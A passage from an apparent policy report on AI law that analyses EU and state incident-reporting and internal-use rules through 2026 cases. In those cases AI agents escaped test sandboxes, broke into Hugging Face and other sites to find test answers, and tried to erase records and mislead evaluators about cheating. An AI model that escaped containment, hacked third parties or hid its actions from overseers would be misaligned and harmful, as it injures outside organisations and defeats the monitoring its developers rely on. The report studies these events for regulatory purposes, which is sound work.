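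Tying the duties to release also conflicts with the Commission's expectation that providers notify it around the start of training, before the model is on the market. A provider could delay notifying by saying it had not decided whether to sell the model. Pistillo's reading leaves less room for delay, because the duties would apply from the first real internal use at the latest.

### The Commission and its critics in October 2026

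In October, the Commission explained when the Act applies to tests that go wrong. The AI Office had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as the first test of the Act's enforcement. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, similarly said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

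Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

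The critics have the better argument on the wording. Under Article 2, an effect on the EU market does not trigger the Act, and an agent that escapes from a test has not gone on sale. The Commission has some support in Article 2(8), which, as adopted in 2024, does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe that way.

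The Commission would do better to focus on what happened before the escape. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument relies on the provider's duty to manage risk throughout a model's life, so the escape itself would not have to be a deployment, but the Act would still have to cover the model. The Hugging Face agents used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission could build its case on that model without settling whether the Act covers unreleased ones.

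Even if the October position were fully accepted, it would help the AI Office only after something had gone wrong. If a company used a model for its own research for a year and the model never left the company's servers, it would not affect the EU market in the way the official described. The AI Office would have no more reason to know about the model than it does now.

### What the states require

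California avoided much of this dispute by regulating internal use explicitly. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

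SB 53 exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so the public can read how a company plans to assess its internal models but not what it found. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for internal models, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential reporting to the state, according to a California State Assembly committee. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report with anonymized information, but only about critical safety incidents.

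Other authorities may not see the summaries either. SB 53 expressly allows California's Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticize similar limits in state laws, using Illinois as their example. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of national security information, and that states lack the expertise and resources to handle such information.

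New York's duties on internal use are almost identical to California's. Developers will send their summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share reports with other government bodies. But the RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit matters mainly for internal models, because the company chooses where to run them, while New Yorkers will use a public chatbot anyway.

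The summaries also depend on the company's own assessments. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York receives the underlying test data or has a way to verify what a company reports. Because SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. The company's published framework limits this somewhat, since it must describe how the company assesses internal risks. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a careful company does not have to disclose more than a careless one.

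### Wider duties and the objections to them

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing between them. A law could define its scope by what a system does, such as whether staff rely on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow the risk closely, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description. A limit on inference compute, the computation used to run a model, would be easier to verify.

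A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so a limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow 250 billion tokens. A safety evaluation with 10,000 tasks of a million tokens each would use 4 percent of that. If 2,000 engineers each used 10 million tokens a day, they would reach the limit in less than two weeks. The limit would therefore leave room for testing and still apply to everyday use. It would miss some dangers, since an agent can break into a server with very few tokens.

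Regulators could require a new assessment when a model gains a dangerous capability or a company gives it a new kind of task. Confidential reports could include the data and methods behind each assessment as well as a summary. Regulators could also require permanent logs and inspect companies. However, companies could train models to pass the tests, and officials would need the expertise to understand the logs. For companies that do not comply, Kwon and Casper consider fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies. The ban would give regulators some leverage over internal use, but not over a company that had no plans to release a model.

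The most common objection to reporting internal models is that it could expose trade secrets. An honest report may show competitors what a company is working on and how well it is going. Kwon and Casper reply that other industries manage this. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins. Confidentiality rules protect what officials learn. This is a good answer to the claim that reporting is impossible, but building an inspectorate that companies trust takes years.

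The security of the reports is a more serious concern. Foreign intelligence services already have reason to target the best internal models, and they would have reason to target a government office that collected reports on all of them. A spy who stole a summary could learn which company to attack, but one who stole weights would have the model itself. The greater danger of stolen weights is a reason to be wary of the Senate bill's power to collect them, and to have officials examine them on the developer's premises where possible. The risk of theft is a much weaker argument against telling a regulator that a model exists, what it can do and who is using it.

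*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers may be liable under the AI Act, even though the Act is meant to exempt scientific research. That risk comes from publication, and a duty on internal use need not increase it. SB 53's duties on internal use, for example, apply only to large developers, which excludes practically every university.

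Large companies also do research, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a broad rule could discourage useful experiments. They reply that developers already do safety and security work for the models they sell, and could build on it to meet the same requirements for comparable internal models. A company that runs hundreds of experimental versions would still face a real burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest reporting at regular intervals, which would let a developer cover many versions in one report instead of filing one each time someone starts using a new model.

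## Which incidents must be reported

A regulator can learn about a model from an incident report even if the developer never had to notify anyone that the model existed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so regulators learned that it existed and something about its capabilities.

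An Article 52 notification would have given the AI Office less information about the prototype's abilities than an incident report, since a notification can contain little more than a compute estimate. But an incident report usually arrives after something has gone wrong. The law's definition of an incident largely determines whether a report arrives and how early.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

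The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

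The Act leaves many of these terms vague, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to set up a reporting process.

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do all this "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days.

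The EU code of practice gives its signatories specific deadlines for a first report, depending on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

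The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day deadline is the most important for hacking incidents, because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A signatory could therefore have to report a break-in under the code even if it caused none of the harms in the Act. But the code is voluntary, so a provider could still argue that the Act did not require a report.

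The code also mentions near misses, which the Act does not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and that a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. But they commit to reporting only serious incidents. The AI Office might therefore first read about a near miss in an updated model report, long after it happened.

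Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. They report to national market surveillance authorities instead of the AI Office, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). This duty will probably matter little before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The postponement does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

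### Critical safety incidents under state law

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
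- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. All the categories except deception require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that if developers report only mass casualties or enormous losses, governments will learn little they would not already know.

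The state laws set a high bar for reporting stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the laws' weights category, whereas the EU code would require a report within five days.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents when its law takes effect in January 2027.

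The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official might not be able to judge from such a report how serious the incident was.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block such activity to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. They escaped the environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test on Hugging Face.

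Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that much of this happened within 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

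On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its chief executive suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, but only the developer could confirm this.

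OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. On July 20, the company found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face, and it told the public on July 21, according to its technical report on the incident.

The European Commission confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had notified it. A spokesman described good cooperation but declined to give details, EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports. On July 31, Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before its public disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of finding the link. The officials did not say whether OpenAI had filed a formal report under Article 55 or had only kept them informed.

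The victim of a breach may also have to report it. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that under the GDPR, an organization must generally notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires the organizations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These duties apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

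However, a victim's reports go to data protection and cybersecurity authorities, and they can contain only what the victim knows. Hugging Face could have described the intrusion perfectly without telling any regulator about OpenAI's prototype.

### Whether EU law required a report

The breach does not fit easily into the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure is difficult to show because Hugging Face closed the security hole and rebuilt the compromised servers. A regulator could argue that the theft of private code and the cost of the cleanup amounted to serious harm to property. If the agents accessed personal data, the regulator might also argue that the incident breached obligations protecting fundamental rights. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it was still checking whether any customer data had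 been affected.

The code of practice fits this incident much better because it expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, which has signed the code, had until July 25 to send a first report, counting from July 20. The Commission had heard from the company by July 23 at the latest.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the incident was reportable under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters wants the Commission to explain how providers should report serious incidents that arise from such testing.

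Even if Bastians and Herbosch are right about the July incident, a duty to report was easier to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the prototype and the agents broke into another company's systems. If the prototype had acted alone and gone no further than the open internet, the AI Office would have struggled to show either that the Act covered the model or that the events met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

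OpenAI's later reports do not clarify the threshold. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis finds it hard to identify any serious harm in that case. But it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

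A provider can have good reasons to report an incident even when it may not be required to. OpenAI had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and Hennis argues that a narrow reading of the definition would have seemed inconsistent with that statement. Such reasons depend on public attention, so they are weaker when nobody outside the company knows about an incident.

### Whether California law required a report

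Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. The breach caused no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 could have required OpenAI to report it only under the deception category. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three elements, all of which must be present, and conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena see a case that the models did this, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

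OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, strengthens the case that the models engaged in deception. It found that models sometimes tried to convince the evaluator that they had not cheated, including by trying to erase or alter records of what they had done. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that misleading an evaluator about where an answer came from is different from subverting the company's security monitoring.

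The deception must also have taken place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not designed to test whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so they think this requirement is arguably met.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's capabilities increases the potential harm somewhat, and a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass injury.

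Although the July breach did limited damage, a regulator could reasonably say that it demonstrated an increased risk because it made a larger attack look more likely. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases in which a model evades its developer's control. The breach, which OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident", involved both, though on a much smaller scale than the law describes.

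Requiring all three elements makes it easy for a developer to conclude that it does not have to report. If its lawyers thought each element was 60 percent likely to be present, and treated the three as independent, they would put the chance that a report was required at about 22 percent. The developer may also need a long investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive, and the regulator cannot check the answer without the information a report would provide. Arnold and Llerena therefore think that deception and loss of control should each be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary.

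### What reporting near misses would have changed

OpenAI had warning signs well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced the activity to the cyberattack evaluation but decided it did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

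Neither event appears to have caused the kind of harm that would make it reportable under the AI Act or most of the state categories. The table below shows when reports would have been due if both events had been reportable as near misses, counting from the June 27 alert and from OpenAI's discovery of the link to Hugging Face on July 20. It includes New York's law, which was not yet in force, and the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act.

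| Rule | Time allowed | Due, counting from June 27 | Due, counting from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | June 30 | July 23 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 2 | July 25 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | July 4 | July 27 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | July 12 | August 4 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before any of the deadlines in the last column, so a shorter deadline counted from July 20 would have made little difference. If the clock had started on June 27, a regulator would have been told at least a week before the break-in began on July 11 under three of the four rules, while California's 15-day deadline would have fallen during the break-in. If it had started in late May, even California's deadline would have passed about a month before the break-in.

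The definition of a reportable incident therefore mattered far more in this case than the number of days allowed for reporting. The main objection is that the people who handled the June alert did not consider it serious enough to stop the evaluation, so they might not have considered it reportable either. A concrete trigger, such as a model under test reaching the internet without permission, would help because staff can usually tell whether it has happened, whereas they could argue for weeks about whether they have lost control of the model.

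### Anthropic's three intrusions

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own past cybersecurity evaluations. It looked at 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three similar incidents, in which a model had entered a real organization's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

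The earliest incident dated back to April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic started its review on July 23, found all three incidents by July 24 and told the affected organizations on July 27. Anthropic published its findings on July 30. Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed them before going public.

Anthropic found incidents within a day or two of starting to look, after missing them for up to three months. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. The duty in Article 55 to "keep track of" serious incidents could support an obligation to search old test records, but the article does not specify how often or how thoroughly a provider must search.

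Spot checks would be a poor substitute for a full search. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If each involved a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 percent chance of finding any of them.

Two of the three organizations could not have reported the breaches either, because they had not noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

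The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mexico Business News reports that all three mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. The break-ins are therefore hard to describe as deception against Anthropic, so California's deception category would be even harder to apply than in OpenAI's case. Whether a model was deceiving its developer or was mistaken about where it was makes little difference to the organization whose systems it entered.

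### Designing a reporting system

Other industries have decades of experience with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, to examine who should report AI incidents, who should receive the reports, which events should count and what should happen afterward.

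Reporting rules depend largely on whether their purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable for them. A company that expects a fine will be less willing to describe its mistakes in detail, especially if the law does not require it to. Wei and Heim find that systems with both purposes are rare because the two often require opposite designs. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

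The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that incident reports on high-risk systems should provide early warning and hold providers accountable. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. Signatories to the code agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. But this wording does not stop the AI Office from investigating reported incidents, so a company's lawyers will still be cautious about reporting.

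In American aviation, pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under a similar arrangement for AI, reports of near misses could go to a testing body and reports of serious incidents to a regulator.

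Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. Only a few developers could have written an anonymous report about an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability. A testing body that kept such a report to itself might also prevent a regulator from acting in time. For the most dangerous near misses, a duty to tell the regulator, combined with some protection from fines, would probably work better than confidentiality.

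Wei and Heim favor collecting information from many sources. One study they cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7 percent of the database and added information to another 7 percent of reports. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

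Information about AI incidents is similarly scattered. In the July case, Hugging Face saw what happened on its own servers, while OpenAI had the records of the test. Anthropic's incidents also involved Irregular, an outside company that provided the testing environment. Requiring testing companies to report what they see would give regulators a second source that does not depend on the developer. California already allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state, but they can report only what they can see.

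Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone. Wei and Heim consider them a good first step but find that they often lack the details needed to prevent a similar incident. Eight of the nine industries they studied also have some other reporting system.

Wei and Heim distinguish four stages to decide which events count. A hazard is a dangerous condition, such as a flaw in a test environment. It becomes a "situation" when something exposes it, such as a capable agent running in that environment. If the agent gets out but does no damage, that is a near miss. A harm event does cause damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Setting the reporting threshold at an earlier stage gives regulators more warning but produces many more reports.

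Careless rules could produce an enormous number of reports. Arnold and Llerena mention the evaluator METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, a regulator would have trouble finding the ones that mattered. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for events that would change the government's understanding of the risks because they are unexpected, show advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. An agency could drop a type of event from the list once it was well understood.

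Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an incident and a fuller report later. Wide categories of reportable incidents are tolerable if each report is short, and the law can reserve long reports for the worst events. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to investigate, since nobody can list in advance every question an incident will raise. One of their questions in July was whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before the breach. The public learned the answer 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, from a technical report the company published voluntarily.

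Reporting forms can also be too narrow if they assume that one system causes one event. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for this assumption. Their example is pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination, though no single algorithm had malfunctioned. The Hugging Face breach likewise involved many agents sharing what they had found, after a series of smaller events that OpenAI did not treat as emergencies. A form that let companies report a pattern of events would suit such cases better.

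Reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's model from the Commission. Küsters takes aviation as a model for establishing what happened, because independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

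### Federal bills on incident reporting

Congress was considering AI incident reporting well before the Hugging Face breach. Wei and Heim list bills from 2024 that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. White House memoranda that year also required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, but only for their government work.

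The bills introduced since the breach would go further, but they differ in how well they would cover a similar event. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover only models that the Commerce Department has already designated, and the department could hardly have designated OpenAI's prototype without knowing about it. To cover prototypes, the bill would need to define the models itself or be paired with a duty to notify the department of powerful internal models.

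The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover such an event because it exempts structured testing, and the FRONTIER Act is part of the dispute over state laws.

CNA describes a bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Such a duty could have covered OpenAI's warning signs in May and June, because it would not require harm to anyone outside the company. Senators are also considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions. The government could then ask about a company's test environments before an incident.

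As of early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect on January 1, 2027.

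## How regulators find out from the press, researchers, victims and insiders

If a developer does not notify a regulator, the regulator has to find out from someone else. The European Commission can designate an unnotified model once it "becomes aware" of it, and the AI Act does not restrict how the Commission becomes aware or define how certain it must be. European data protection authorities, by comparison, consider a company aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. The Commission can start asking questions on much weaker evidence, such as a newspaper article or an anonymous email.

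The Commission must know which provider to ask before it can send a formal request for information, but it does not have to prove a violation. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A provider that ignores a request or answers misleadingly can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

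A useful tip therefore names a company and describes something the company can confirm or deny. With AI agents, identifying the company is often harder than describing what happened, because people can see what an agent did on a website without seeing who was running it.

### The German wiki

Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board. They were working on evaluation tasks and left results, links and answers for one another. Anyone can edit the site, but OpenAI had allowed the agents only to read it, according to The Brussels Times.

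Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published a report on the activity on September 4. They attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, ABC Color reports. That averages about 370 edits a day over the 40 days from May 24, when the agents first managed to edit the wiki. Other accounts mention more than 15,000 edits or about 18,000 messages. tbreak cites the same report for the 18,000 figure but calls it a count of posts, so some of the difference probably comes from counting posts instead of edits.

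A moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, but no published account suggests that a regulator heard about it then. The researchers found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorized agent activity. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter that broke the story, describes how the researchers linked the pages to OpenAI. The edits came faster than a person could type and dealt with the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

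These clues are fairly weak, since anyone can choose a username and Azure has a vast number of customers. The visitors to the wiki were better evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by about July 2, nine days before the Hugging Face breach began and 64 days before the researchers published.

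Insiders gave Reuters information that the researchers could not see. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen an internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said it could not respond properly to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it in advance.

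OpenAI confirmed the incident by the next day, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The company described the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior.

On September 7, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was fully aware of the wiki incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date determines whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The date would also show how much the AI Office relied on the researchers to learn of the incident. If OpenAI filed in July, the office knew about the wiki before the public did. If OpenAI filed on the weekend after the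 Reuters article, the office probably learned of the incident from the press.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, makes the timing more confusing because it says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident at all. Perhaps OpenAI reported it only after the press had the story, and Euractiv did not count that. Regnier might also have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, but this seems less likely, since both ABC Color and The Brussels Times understood him to mean the wiki. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing the date of OpenAI's report.

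After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar incidents. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. It faced no penalty for refusing. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

### What outside researchers can find

Outside researchers are good at finding traces that agents leave on the public internet, and anyone can check their evidence once they publish it. The German report set off a wider search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that members of Swarmchasers, a Discord group, say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read what the agents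 wrote, but for most of the sites they have not been able to identify the company behind the agents.

Some of the finds are still informative. Fortune (2026) describes a chemistry wiki that agents edited nearly 30 times between May and July, and text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. On a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, agents had requested a single news address tens of thousands of times. The requests left the agents' database queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. A regulator could ask the key's issuer whose account it belonged to, and the answer would be much stronger evidence than a username.

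Independent researchers also uncovered the RubyGems incident. They wrote on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI by September 18, so the researchers' account may have been enough to prompt that contact, even with the main allegation in dispute.

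Researchers can find only what agents leave in public, and they often find it late. The agents in the Hugging Face breach coordinated through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services, where a web search would have found nothing. The DseWiki agents had been inactive for nearly two months when the researchers found their messages.

A developer can give outside researchers access, but then it also controls what they see. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups must consider how much scrutiny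 they can apply without losing access.

A regulator can rely on this kind of review for the events it covers, but should not conclude that nothing else happened. The regulator can ask the company for the review's terms and for records from outside the period it covered.

### What victims notice

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its servers, but many victims would not have the staff or equipment to do so. The agents that researchers found in September tended to use obscure sites. Reuters lists a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a 20-year-old site about text-editing software. None of the owners replied to Reuters. A system that relied on complaints from the owners would probably have missed all these cases.

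Even a victim who notices the event may not recognize it as a matter for an AI regulator. To the moderator of DseWiki, thousands of unwanted edits could have looked like ordinary spam. The moderator began deleting the pages, which is the natural response but can destroy evidence that an investigator would need. Server logs are especially useful because they record when each visitor arrived and from which network address, but many websites keep them for only a few weeks. A regulator that hears about a case early can ask the website's owner to save the logs.

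A victim's rights when complaining depend on the law. Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organization to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. But those authorities mainly supervise AI systems, not general-purpose models. If the agents exposed personal data, the people affected can complain under the GDPR instead. The data protection authority must investigate to an appropriate extent, and the complainant can go to court if it does not report on progress within three months.

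### Clearview AI and the press

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. A client uploads a photograph of a person and receives other pictures of that person, with links to the web pages they came from. On January 18, 2020, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Clearview had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and many other sites. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service in the previous year. Hill began investigating after a researcher obtained documents about the company through a public-records request to a police department.

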